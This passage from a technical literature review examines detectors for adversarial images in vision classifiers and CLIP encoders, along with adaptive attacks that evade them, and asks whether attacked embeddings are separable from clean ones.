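The detector can therefore distinguish hidden images from clean ones without having trained on that attack. But its boundary is curved, and the deepest features it uses on the ResNet-50 come from the 14th of 16 blocks. It doesn't use the penultimate-layer embedding, so its success is not evidence that hidden and clean images are separable there, linearly or otherwise.

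Yao and colleagues also compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, to remove some of the fine detail that attacks exploit. This raised the AUC against the fully informed attacker to between 98.7% and 100%. Such high scores need independent confirmation, because part of the gain may reflect a weaker attack. Compression blocks exact gradients, so the attacker had to approximate them. The attack without compression also used a fixed balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, and a different balance might have lowered the 90% AUC.

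### A recent defence that ignores the embedding

According to *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), most detection methods for medical attacks are designed for classifiers, and little work covers networks that outline organs or tumours. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) describe a defence for classifiers that does not use hidden features. They add random noise to an image and measure how much the network's output changes. Faint noise that is stronger than the attack's changes tends to disrupt the attack and restore the original label, while the output for a clean image changes only slightly. They flag an image if its output changes by more than twice the standard deviation seen in clean images.

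They tested the method on chest X-rays, fundus images and brain MRI with three networks, including a vision transformer, against FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool. On average, it detected 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The weakest result was 81.7% detection against FGSM on fundus images, with 4.6% false positives. The method's success suggests that added noise easily changed the wrong labels in these tests, even though PGD usually produces wrong labels with very high confidence. An attacker who knew of the check could search for images that keep their wrong label under added noise, which none of the four attacks is designed to do.

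## Comparisons across layers and evidence from CLIP encoders

Most of the detectors described so far compare an image's embedding with those of other images, but a detector can also compare how several layers respond to the same image. An attack changes the pixels only slightly, so the early layers respond to an attacked photograph of a cat much as they did to the original, while the last layers respond as they would to a dog. A detector could pick up this mismatch even if the penultimate-layer embedding lay in the middle of the embeddings of clean dog images. The success of such a detector is therefore not evidence that a boundary separates adversarial from clean images in the penultimate layer.

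### Predicting the embedding from earlier layers

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, take the outputs of three early or middle layers, keep a slice of each, and join the slices into one vector. They train a small neural network on clean images only to predict the penultimate-layer embedding from that vector. The detection score is the squared difference between the predicted and actual embeddings. An attack hardly changes the predictor's input, so the prediction should stay close to the original image's embedding. The error should be large because the attack moves the actual embedding away from the original.

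This works only if the chosen layers are early enough that the attack has barely changed their outputs, but late enough that a small network can predict the embedding from those outputs. Mumcu and Yilmaz tried four choices of layers on DeiT, a vision transformer, with CIFAR-100. The table gives AUCs in percent against PGD and PIF, which perturbs the image in patches.

| Attention layers used for the prediction | PGD | PIF |
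|---|---|---|
| First | 69.7 | 74.4 |
| 5th, 6th and 7th | 86.7 | 97.2 |
| 8th, 13th and 17th | 75.1 | 74.6 |
| Last | 56.7 | 52.1 |

Predicting the embedding from the last attention layer detects attacks little better than guessing. The attack has already taken effect by that layer, and the step from there to the embedding is about as predictable for attacked images as for clean ones. This is also weak evidence that the attacked features in this network are not extreme outliers, because a predictor trained only on clean images would probably make large errors on inputs far outside the range of its training data. However, nobody measured how unusual the embeddings themselves were.

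The main experiments cover six classifiers, three convolutional and three transformers, on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Across seven attacks, including BIM and PGD, the detector's AUC averaged 99% on ImageNet and 97% on CIFAR-100, and the lowest was 85%. For DeiT on CIFAR-100, Mumcu and Yilmaz used layers 5 to 7, and the AUCs in their main results match the best row above, so they seem to have chosen the layers using the same attacked images they used to evaluate the detector. The layers they used for DeiT on ImageNet would have scored about 75% on CIFAR-100.

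The clean set contained only correctly classified images and the adversarial set only misclassified ones, so part of the score may come from recognising mistakes. The comparison also exaggerates the gap between this detector and the simpler defences. Feature squeezing, one of these defences, simplifies the image and measures how much the output changes. Its AUC on one CIFAR-100 network was between 1% and 11%, so reversing the sign of its score would have given an AUC of 89% to 99%. Mumcu and Yilmaz did not compare their method with a detector that uses the penultimate layer alone.

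In an adaptive test, they ran 200 steps of PGD against a vision transformer, with an objective that raised the classifier's loss and lowered the detector's score. The detector shuffled the order of its three slices at test time to make the attack harder. Its AUC fell to between 78% and 81% and was nearly the same for every budget from 4 to 128 on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

That flat result suggests that the attack was weak. Every image allowed under a budget of 4 is also allowed under a budget of 128, so a well-optimised attack should do at least as well with the larger budget. It would probably do much better, since it could shift each colour value by half the full range. The shuffling may have made the gradients less useful, or the single fixed balance between the two goals may have been a poor choice. A stronger attack would probably reduce the AUC to below 78%.

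### Reconstructing earlier layers from the embedding

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) assume that an attack's effect jumps between a few pairs of neighbouring layers rather than growing smoothly with depth. In their first test, recovery testing, they train small networks on clean images to reconstruct each intermediate layer's features from the penultimate-layer embedding. If an attacked image of a cat has an embedding like a dog's, the reconstruction should resemble a dog's intermediate features, while the actual features still resemble a cat's.

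The test combines the reconstruction errors of the layers, e_k, into one score:

(log n − H) × log(average of e_k),

where n is the number of layers and H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax has turned them into shares. The first factor is zero if every layer has the same error and largest if one layer accounts for nearly all of it. The second factor grows with the overall size of the errors. An image scores high if its errors are both large and concentrated in a few layers.

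The output layer can't be reconstructed from a later layer because there isn't one, so Yun and colleagues add a second test called logit-layer testing. They learn up to six slight image transformations that disturb a clean image's intermediate features but leave its predicted probabilities nearly unchanged. For a new image, the score rises with the change in output and falls with the change in features. The score also gives more weight to images the network is uncertain about. An attacked image should score high because its label is easy to change, so a small disturbance of the features changes the output a lot.

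The combined test converts each score to its position on a normal curve fitted to clean images, squares the two positions and adds them. Because of the squaring, it flags unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. A two-sided check like this might catch the hidden X-ray attacks of Yao and colleagues.

The experiments used a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. The table gives AUCs in percent.

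| Attack | CIFAR-10: recovery | CIFAR-10: logit layer | CIFAR-10: combined | ImageNet: recovery | ImageNet: logit layer | ImageNet: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.93 | 97.50 | 99.85 | 94.31 | 96.18 | 97.60 |
| PGD | 96.89 | 98.61 | 99.37 | 99.99 | 97.89 | 99.99 |
| CW | 99.99 | 97.08 | 99.91 | 92.18 | 94.06 | 91.19 |
| AutoAttack | 99.99 | 99.60 | 99.99 | – | – | – |
| Square Attack | 85.38 | 97.47 | 95.95 | – | – | – |

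Yun and colleagues plotted how reconstruction error varies across layers on CIFAR-10. Some attacks produced sharp peaks, as the assumption predicts, but PGD and Square Attack produced fairly smooth curves like those of clean images. They conclude that these two attacks act mainly at the output layer. For PGD, this explanation doesn't fit the ImageNet results, where recovery testing detected the attack almost perfectly and did better than logit-layer testing. The depth at which an attack can be detected therefore seems to depend on the network as well as the attack.

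The comparison includes Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which scored only 51% to 62% on CIFAR-10, but no detector trained on the penultimate-layer embedding alone.

Their adaptive test used Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to fool a classifier and its detector together. They report robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly or the detector flags. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.4% with a budget of 0.01 and 33.7% with the dataset's standard budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. At the larger budget and the same threshold, four older detectors scored 0%. A fifth, BEYOND, which checks whether altered versions of an image agree in a separate large network, scored 13.8%.

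### Distance from class centres

*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* uses a simpler comparison. For each class, the detector averages the training images' features after every residual block, giving a path of class centres through the network. It then computes a test image's cosine similarity to each class centre at each block, and a weighted sum over the blocks gives the image's similarity to each class's path. The detector flags the image if the highest sum is below a threshold.

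The detector leaves out the last blocks because features there cluster so tightly that the similarities are too high to be useful. This suggests that, by the penultimate layer, the embeddings of attacked images point almost as closely towards some class centre as those of clean images do. That agrees with the finding of Su and colleagues that targeted attacks land close to the target's class mean. In both cases, the attacked embeddings could still be unusually long.

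The experiments used CIFAR-10 and AutoPGD, a self-tuning version of PGD, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The earlier detection rate of 80.28% came from a ResNet-20 with compact classes, at its best threshold. An ordinary ResNet-18 reached a similar 82.8%, so compactness seems to matter little. The threshold was set using both attacked and clean images, so a defender who had never seen the attack would probably do somewhat worse.

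The paper gives no false-positive rate, but its other results imply a lower limit. The method relabels flagged images using the class centres of the middle blocks. For the ResNet-20, this raised accuracy on attacked images from 4.9% to 44.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.0% to 82.8%. Only flagged images can get a new label, so the detector flagged at least 9% of the clean images. By the same reasoning, it flagged at least 12% for the ResNet-18. The paper reports no adaptive test, and an attacker who also targeted the middle blocks could undermine both the detection and the relabelling.

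### Contrastive auxiliary networks

Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, transform the features before comparing them. They leave the classifier unchanged and attach a small trainable block to each layer, which reduces the layer's output to a low-dimensional unit vector. They train the blocks only on clean images, using a loss borrowed from face recognition. The loss adds a fixed margin to the angle between an image's vector and its class centre, which forces each class into a tight cluster far from the others. The idea is that an image crossing from one class to another is easier to notice when the classes are clearly separated.

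The new vectors replace the raw features in an existing detector, such as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors or Deep Neural Rejection. Deep Neural Rejection trains Gaussian-kernel SVMs on several layers and rejects an image if their combined score fits no class. Mizrahi and colleagues tested both detectors on CIFAR-10, six ImageNet classes, and a set of photographs of 45 mammal species, using three classifiers and the PGD, CW and AutoAttack attacks.

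The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of adversarial images caught with the share of flagged images that are adversarial. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7%, which is the baseline for comparison. The new features raised the average F1 from 82.1% to 87.3% for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and from 78.3% to 90.1% for Deep Neural Rejection.

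The second gain is very uneven. On raw features, Deep Neural Rejection scored at least 97.3% in three of the nine combinations of network and dataset, and the new features made it worse for every attack in those three. In the other six, it scored between 66.4% and 77.4% on raw features, often no better than flagging every image. The improvement in the average comes from these six, which include all three vision transformers. Mizrahi and colleagues also chose the threshold with the highest F1 separately for every attack and network, which a defender could not do in practice.

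A t-SNE plot illustrates the idea with one attacked ImageNet image across the layers of a ResNet-50. In the raw features, the image blends in with the clean clusters, while in the new features it crosses between classes. If many attacked images blended in this way at the last layer, that would be evidence against separability there, but one image can't show how common this is.

The adaptive attack is a form of feature matching that moves an image's features at several layers towards those of clean images from the nearest wrong class. It reduced the F1 of Deep Neural Rejection with the new features to 70.0% on average. In four of the nine combinations, the score was between 66.4% and 66.6%, about what flagging every image would achieve. On raw features, the average was 67.5% for Deep Neural Rejection and 71.2% for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, so the new features gave almost no protection once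 the attacker took the detector into account.

### Is the difference clearest in the penultimate layer?

These four experiments don't show which single layer best separates attacked from clean images, because none of them compares its detector with one trained on the penultimate layer alone. Wang and colleagues come closest to this comparison with their single-block detectors, which detected AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 better from raw pixels than from the last block.

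How easily an attack can be detected at a given layer depends on how far it moves the features compared with how much clean images vary there. Attacks usually move the features farthest in the late layers, but clean images of different classes also differ most in those layers, so they are not necessarily the best place to detect an attack. A small shift in an early layer could be easy to detect if clean images never vary in that direction, while a much larger late-layer shift that moves an embedding from the cats to the dogs may look normal. Detectors that compare layers avoid this problem by using the image's own early features to estimate where its embedding should be.

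### Concept probes on fruit and vegetables

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned images so that an image's embedding points in a similar direction to its caption's. To use CLIP as a classifier without further training, one embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding.

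A small preliminary experiment with CLIP's image encoder tested whether an attacked image's embedding takes on properties of the target class. The experimenters trained a classifier on top of the encoder to recognise 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables. They also labelled the pictures with simple colour and shape concepts, and trained linear probes (logistic regressions) to predict from each layer's activations whether each concept was present. They then attacked a picture of a lemon with an iterative version of FGSM until the classifier labelled it a tomato.

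In the last layer, the output of the probe for "ovaloid", the shape of a lemon, gradually fell during the attack, and the output of the probe for "sphere" rose. In the first layer and a middle layer, the output of the "sphere" probe hardly changed. When the target was a banana, which is yellow like a lemon, the output of the "yellow" probe stayed the same in all three layers.

If these results are typical, the attack gives the embedding some of the properties of a tomato and keeps those that both fruits share, rather than moving it to an arbitrary place that is labelled "tomato". That would make attacked embeddings harder to separate from clean ones, because they would resemble clean embeddings of the target class.

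But a linear probe measures position along only one direction, and its score has no upper limit, so an embedding far beyond all the real tomatoes would also count as a sphere. The attacked embedding could therefore lie among the tomatoes or be an extreme outlier. Shape and class are also closely related in this dataset, so raising the "tomato" score may by itself raise the "sphere" probe's score. The shape probes worked less well in early layers even on clean images, which could explain why they did not respond there.

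The experimenters were not confident that the probes measured the intended concepts. They suggested flagging images on which the early-layer and late-layer probes disagree, but they tested only a handful of examples and reported no detection rate.

### Attacks on CLIP itself

When CLIP is used as a classifier, its image embedding serves as the penultimate-layer embedding. The logit for a class is a constant times the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the embedding of the sentence describing the class, so it is linear in the image embedding once that embedding is scaled to length 1. Because of this scaling, an attack can't raise the logits by making the image embedding longer, which removes one possible way to detect it. An attacked embedding can still be unusual if it points closer to a class's sentence embedding than clean images' embeddings do, or in some other direction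 that is rare among clean images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare each image with 70 general sentences about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The 70 similarities are linear in the scaled embedding, but the detector reduces them to 43 numbers by non-linear steps. These numbers include:

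- the average, spread and maximum of the similarities within each category;
- how smoothly the similarities vary between related sentences;
- how far the two strongest categories are from their usual pattern on clean images;
- how much the similarities change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast.

A small neural network then labels the image clean or adversarial, so the experiment does not test for a flat boundary.

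They tested three versions of the image encoder on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10. The five attacks were PGD, PGD with momentum, CW, AutoAttack, and a "flow" attack that slightly warps the image. Detectors trained separately for each attack had AUCs from 91.0% to nearly 100%. A detector trained only on PGD had AUCs from 90.1% to 99.8% on the other four attacks. This is better transfer than in most of the results on ordinary classifiers, but the CW attack here was set to reach a logit lead of 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong label. That made it much more like PGD than the minimal CW attack that was hard to detect elsewhere.

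Confidence alone also explains some of the results. On Tiny ImageNet with the ViT-B/32 encoder, a baseline that used only the largest softmax output scored 99.5% against CW and 97.0% against AutoAttack, while the full detector scored 91.7% and 91.0%. On STL-10, however, the baseline scored only 58% to 74% against CW, while the full detector scored at least 97.5%.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of 97.2% against PGD and caught 86.6% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate when it used only a single embedding of the image. Adding slightly altered copies of the image raised these figures to 98.7% and 92.9%.

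Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested four detectors that use only the embedding's position relative to clean embeddings: distance to the nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and LID. GeoDetect (Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kinds of measurement. Its premise is that clean embeddings in models such as CLIP occupy a thin, unevenly stretched region, and that attacks push images out of it. The comparison used only attacks that targeted both the detector and the classifier. The table gives AUCs in percent, averaged over PGD, CW and the flow attack.

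| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 69.2 | 73.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Kernel density | 68.9 | 75.2 |
| LID | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Responses to 70 sentences | 79.3 | 83.8 |

All four embedding detectors still did better than guessing against the adaptive attacks, but none was good enough to be useful. The drop in their performance cannot be measured without their scores against ordinary attacks. The sentence-based detector's AUC against PGD fell from 98.9% to 82.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.0% to 86.0% on STL-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give few details of how the attacks balanced their two aims, so a better-tuned attack might lower these figures further.

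### CLIP as a detector for other networks

In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) attack four classifiers other than CLIP and use CLIP only to inspect the resulting images. They compare each image with ten sentences about image quality, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". From 200 clean images, they calculate the mean and standard deviation of each similarity and the first principal component of the ten standardised similarities, the combination that varies most. A new image's score is its position along that component.

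Although Krakover and colleagues do not present it this way, the result is a linear detector. If ẑ is the image's CLIP embedding scaled to length 1, t_j is the scaled embedding of sentence j, m_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of its similarities, and v_j is its weight in the principal component, the score is

Σ v_j (t_j·ẑ − m_j) / s_j = w·ẑ + b, with w = Σ v_j t_j / s_j.

Its AUC is therefore a lower bound on the AUC of the best hyperplane for the same scaled embeddings. On Tiny ImageNet, the AUCs across the four classifiers, in percent, were as follows, with a budget of 8/255 for attacks that use one.

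| Attack | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.8 | 99.6 |
| PGD | 95.4 | 99.7 |
| AutoAttack | 96.8 | 99.8 |
| BIM | 83.2 | 99.4 |
| Square Attack | 93.6 | 98.2 |
| CW | 62.8 | 86.3 |
| DeepFool | 63.5 | 85.6 |

A single linear boundary thus nearly separates clean images from those produced by several kinds of attack. A likely reason is that these attacks do not target CLIP, so CLIP probably responds to the texture they add, whatever the wrong label. Krakover and colleagues found the shared shift that a linear detector needs, with the average CLIP embedding of attacked images moving steadily farther from the clean average as the perturbation budget grew.

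However, how well the images separate depends on the direction chosen. The sentence "A noisy image" gave almost no separation for any attack, although "An image with noise", which means nearly the same thing, gave good separation for most attacks. Overlap between clean and adversarial images along one direction is therefore weak evidence against linear separability.

It is less clear that the detector recognises attacks in particular. A simple wavelet estimate of pixel noise, which uses no neural network, scored 94% to nearly 100% against FGSM and 87% to 97% against PGD. Krakover and colleagues report no test on unattacked photographs with ordinary noise, which the detector might also flag. The wavelet estimate was at chance level against CW and DeepFool, while CLIP did better, so the embedding contains some information beyond the amount of noise. Krakover and colleagues suggest that these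 two attacks are harder to detect because their changes follow the edges of objects and look less like noise. Both attacks also make smaller changes, which alone may explain the difficulty.

Krakover and colleagues call the method zero-shot because it isn't trained on attacked images, but they chose the sentences based on how well those sentences separated clean from attacked validation images. They also compared AUCs to choose the principal component over simpler averages, and for one classifier those AUCs are identical to the ones in their main results. The reported figures are therefore probably slightly too high.

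A Mahalanobis detector that used the attacked classifiers' own features and was tuned to each attack had a lower average AUC than the CLIP detector on three of the four classifiers and a higher one on the fourth (88.9% against 85.0%). A version apparently tuned only on FGSM transferred poorly to PGD on a ResNet-34, where it scored 91.9% against FGSM but 13.1% against PGD. On the fourth classifier, a ConvNeXt, it scored 98.3% against PGD.

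None of the attacks in this experiment was designed to evade the CLIP detector. CLIP's weights are public and the detector's score is a linear function of the scaled embedding, so an attacker could easily add the score to the attack objective and lower it while fooling the classifier.

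## Adaptive attacks on detectors for natural images

Researchers have tried adaptive attacks on many detectors for ordinary image classifiers, and the attacks have usually worked, often with little or no extra change to the image. Most of these experiments attack only one trained detector, although one group retrained its detector after each defeat and attacked it again. Feature-matching attacks provide the most direct evidence on whether any boundary exists, because no boundary can separate two identical embeddings.

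### Giving one image the embedding of another

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues altered a source image so that the network's internal representation of it closely resembled that of an unrelated guide image. In one example, the embedding of a car image became almost identical to that of a dog image, while the picture still showed the car. They worked mainly with Caffenet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, whose penultimate layer has 4,096 units.

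In most experiments, the attack changed no colour value by more than 10/255. At that limit, it reduced the distance from the source's embedding to the guide's by an average of 88%, compared with 68% at 5/255 and 95% at 25/255. Although the attack's objective did not use labels, Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 of 100 random pairs and never gave it the source's label. Five other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

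Sabour and colleagues then tested whether the altered images were typical of the region around their guides. On Caffenet, 71% of altered images had the same three nearest neighbours as their guide, and 95% shared at least two. A Gaussian model of the guide's neighbourhood fitted the altered images well, and a comparison of the directions to nearby points gave the same result. They concluded that the altered images were inliers.

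Such a model poorly fitted the embeddings from an attack designed only to cause a wrong label. That attack also changed the share of active units in the penultimate layer by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with 7 for feature matching. If most attacks change total activation in the same direction, a linear detector can use that change, which seems to be smaller with feature matching.

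### Nearness and linear separability

An attack that removes 88% of the distance still leaves 12%, which can be many standard deviations in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose that clean embeddings varied equally in all 4,096 directions, with standard deviation σ. The typical distance between two of them would be σ√(2 × 4,096), or about 91σ, and 12% of that is about 11σ. If that remainder pointed in the same direction for every attacked image, a hyperplane perpendicular to that direction would separate the two sets almost perfectly. Real embeddings vary mainly in far fewer directions. If they varied equally in only 100, the remainder would be about 1.7σ, and a shared shift of that size within those directions would give an AUC of about 88%.

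The remainders need not share a direction, though. If sources and guides come from the same collection of images, and the attack stops 12% short on the straight line from source to guide, each remainder points from the guide towards its source. Over many random pairs, the remainders average to zero. The attacked embeddings therefore have the same mean as the clean ones, so no hyperplane can separate the two sets exactly.

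A detector with a curved boundary might still succeed in that case. Each attacked embedding would be a weighted average of two clean ones, so its squared distance from the overall mean would be about 21% smaller than usual, which is easy to detect in high dimensions. A result from Sabour and colleagues may reflect this effect. They ranked the images in each class by average distance to their three nearest neighbours, and on Caffenet no altered image ranked higher than its guide, with a median difference of 6 percentage points. If low ranks mean close neighbours, the altered images were in slightly denser regions than real ones, much as the hidden X-ray attack made images look more typical than clean ones.

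Sabour and colleagues left training a detector on their altered images to future work, since it would need a large and varied set of such images. Their experiment therefore makes a general claim of separability less plausible, but it does not measure how well the best new hyperplane would separate altered images from clean ones.

The attack worked on some handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, but others needed such large perturbations that traces of the guide image became visible. On a version of Caffenet retrained to recognise photographic styles, it often failed to bring an image's penultimate-layer embedding close to the guide's. The difficulty with small images is consistent with the medical attack's weaker results on CIFAR-10.

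Training does not seem to cause the vulnerability, since perturbations of up to 10/255 also removed 88% of the distance on a network with random orthonormal weights. The local linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed does not seem to explain it either. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, the resulting images kept at least 80% of the original distance.

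### LOTS against face recognition and OpenMax

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, developed an attack that has the same aim but needs less computation. They tried it on face-recognition systems that store an average embedding for each person and accept a photograph if its embedding is close enough to that average. They set the threshold so that the systems would accept one in a thousand unaltered photographs of impostors.

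Rozsa and colleagues took photographs of 12 people and tried to make each pass as every other person in a collection of 2,622. Attacks on the complete classification network failed for only 41 to 45 identities per photograph, and systems that compared embeddings were even easier to fool. The attacks had no fixed limit on pixel changes, so the researchers used a measure of visual similarity to judge how noticeable the changes were. By that measure, imitating an average embedding usually altered the picture less than attacking the output directly.

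These systems have no separate detector, but the distance threshold does a similar job by accepting only embeddings in a small region around a person's average embedding. If that whole region lies on the clean side of a linear detector, any image whose embedding falls in the region also passes the detector.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (*Adversarial Robustness*, 2017) then used LOTS against OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax layer that can label an image "unknown". OpenMax compares an image's logits with the average logits of each class, and earlier work had reported that it corrected or rejected many adversarial images. Rozsa et al. took eight photographs, two artificial patterns and two images of random noise, and tried to perturb each one so that it would be classified as each of the classes the network knew.

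One attack on OpenMax aimed for extreme logits, very high for the target class and very low for all the others. It succeeded for 64.5% to 91.0% of target classes, depending on the photograph. A second version aimed for the target class's average logits and succeeded for 97.2% to 100%. The resulting images did not differ significantly in visual quality from images made against the ordinary softmax network. OpenMax can reject an image whose logits are far beyond those of clean images, and aiming for the average avoids this.

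OpenMax failed here as a fixed detector, since Rozsa and colleagues did not adjust it after the attack. The embedding can also change without changing any logit, so a detector that reads the embedding might have found differences that OpenMax could not. Gorbett and Blanchard expected such attacks to break their linear SVM and named LOTS as an example, but did not test it. Researchers still use LOTS, for example in *FAME* (2026), to move the embedding of one face towards that of another.

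### Ten published detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were significantly less effective than researchers had believed against a strong attack that did not account for the detector. When the attacks were tailored to each detector, five detectors gave no additional robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner also defeated the detectors without access to the trained copies, by attacking substitutes.

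Their results for two detectors that work from the image show how misleading an oblivious test can be. The first, a classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, detected 98.5% of ordinary attacks on handwritten digits. A tailored attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The second, a separate detection network, detected 98% of ordinary attacks, and evading it took an average change of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the tailored attacks needed less than 5% more change than attacks on an unprotected network.

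At least three of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked use hidden-layer activations, according to *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2018). These are a neural network attached to an intermediate layer, the kernel density detector of Feinman and colleagues, and a cascade of linear SVMs, each applied to the principal components of a convolutional layer. Carlini and Wagner evaded all three. The cascade is the closest of the ten to a linear detector on embeddings, although it applies a sequence of linear tests rather than a single hyperplane.

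Pang and colleagues repeated the tailored attack on the kernel-density detector, using an ordinary ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10. Nearly every attacked image had a density above the median for the training images, so a detector with any reasonable threshold would have accepted them. The typical change to a colour value was only 1.26 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties people had thought intrinsic to adversarial images are not intrinsic. Their experiments support this to the extent that an attacker can avoid each property the ten detectors relied on. However, they attacked fixed detectors. For the two image-based detectors above, they report no new detector trained on the evasive images, so we cannot tell from those results whether the images could still have been separated from clean ones.

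They also found that the obvious choice of attack objective often makes a detector look much more robust than it is. A detector may therefore withstand one adaptive attack only because that attack was poorly designed.

### Retraining the detector in rounds

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, retrained a detector on the attacks that had evaded it. They started with a statistical test that adds random noise to an image and measures how its logits change. In ordinary adversarial images, noise tends to raise the logit of the true class. The test's designers had reported that it caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 1% false-positive rate.

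Hosseini and colleagues first built a stronger detector on the same idea. They trained a small neural network to recognise attacks from an image's logits and its average logits under noise. They then attacked both detectors with a method designed to make both sets of logits resemble the averages for clean images of the target class. All attacks had a budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each detector caught at one noise level, with a threshold that flags 5% of clean images.

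| Detector | Ordinary attack | Attack made to withstand noise | Attack that imitates clean logits | Attack on the detector itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | 99.9 | 48.8 | 2.2 | – |
| Neural network | 100 | 93.5 | 1.6 | – |
| Neural network trained on imitations | – | – | 62.7 | 1.7 |
| Neural network retrained for 25 rounds | – | – | 83.1 | 2.9 |

The paper that introduced the statistical test considered an attacker who tries to make adversarial images that withstand noise. This attack is much weaker than imitation, and it barely reduced the neural network's detection rate at this threshold. If Hosseini and colleagues had tested only this attack, the detector would have looked robust.

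The imitation attack took detection below 5%, so both detectors flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. Like the hidden medical attack, it probably made its images too typical, because it aimed for average logits. This would also help explain why a neural network trained on the attacked images caught 62.7% of new ones. Attacked and clean images still differed in their logits even though the original detectors failed. But the network's boundary was curved, so the result does not show that a hyperplane could separate them.

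When Hosseini and colleagues attacked the new detector directly, it caught only 1.7% of the images. They then retrained it over 25 rounds, each time attacking the current detector and adding 1,000 of the resulting images to its training set. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of the images from a fresh attack on it. The attacks designed to evade the detector still fooled the classifier, and they stayed within the same pixel budget as the ordinary attack, so the detector did not even force the attacker to use a larger budget.

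Hosseini and colleagues conclude that statistics of the logits cannot be used to detect adversarial images. Their evidence is strong for a detector that the attacker can inspect, since 25 rounds of retraining made almost no difference. But the attacker always moved last, and they do not report how well a detector trained on the final attack would catch further images from it, so the logits may still have been separable. The 62.7% from the first round suggests that such a detector could do well above chance.

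The detector in the experiment also received only logits, measured with and without noise. In a ten-class network, these are ten linear combinations of the embedding. A detector that reads the whole embedding has more information, but the attacker can also include the whole embedding in the objective.

Retraining linear detectors has another problem. A defender could keep the hyperplane from every round and flag an image if any of them flags it. If each had a false-positive rate of 1%, 25 of them together could flag up to 25% of clean images. The region they all accept would still contain most clean embeddings, so an attack that successfully imitates one of those would pass every hyperplane, including those from future rounds.

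### Attacks on two goals at once

An adaptive attack usually minimizes a weighted sum of two losses, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that this often wastes much of the perturbation budget. The attack may lower the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right label, or make the classifier confidently wrong while the detector still flags the image. A weight that works at the end of the search may also fail at the start.

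Their attack is designed to make progress on whichever goal is unmet without undoing progress on the other. They tested it on four published detectors for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In every case, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% and the detector's AUC below 50%. The attacks had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing just any wrong label. The waste they describe may also explain why a larger budget made little difference in one adaptive test of a layer-comparison detector.

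One of the four detectors, Dense Layer Analysis, is closely related to the subject of this report. Its designers trained a second neural network to tell clean images from adversarial ones using the activations of a classifier's dense layers. They reported an accuracy of at least 73.9% against each individual attack. Like the other three detectors, it did worse than guessing against the new attack.

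Another method, trapdoor detection, deliberately adds weaknesses to the classifier. The defender trains it to respond to particular small patterns, hoping that an attacker's search will find them because they change the label easily. Each pattern produces a typical set of activations, called its signature. The detector flags an image if the cosine similarity between the image's activations and a signature exceeds a threshold. As with CLIP, this similarity is linear in the scaled activations, so each signature defines a flat boundary.

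FGSM, a simple attack, reduced the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector recognised the attacked images with an AUC of 99.4%. The detector's designers had also reported that only 2% of attacks got past both the classifier and the detector at a budget of 0.01. Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded on 100% of images at that budget, with the detection threshold set to flag 5% of clean images.

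Even when the detector's threshold was set to flag half of all clean images, the attack's success rate was 92% to 93% according to the results table and above 99.9% according to the text. The defence's designers checked the attacked images and confirmed that they evaded detection.

The trapdoors attract an attacker who seeks only a wrong label. An attacker who also lowers the similarity to the signatures has a reason to exploit weaknesses in the classifier that the defender did not plant. Bryniarski and colleagues did not train new detectors on their attacked images, so the failure concerns the existing signatures and boundaries. The trapdoor detector's score, with its sign reversed, would still have carried some information about which images were attacked.

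### Training the classifier to help the detector

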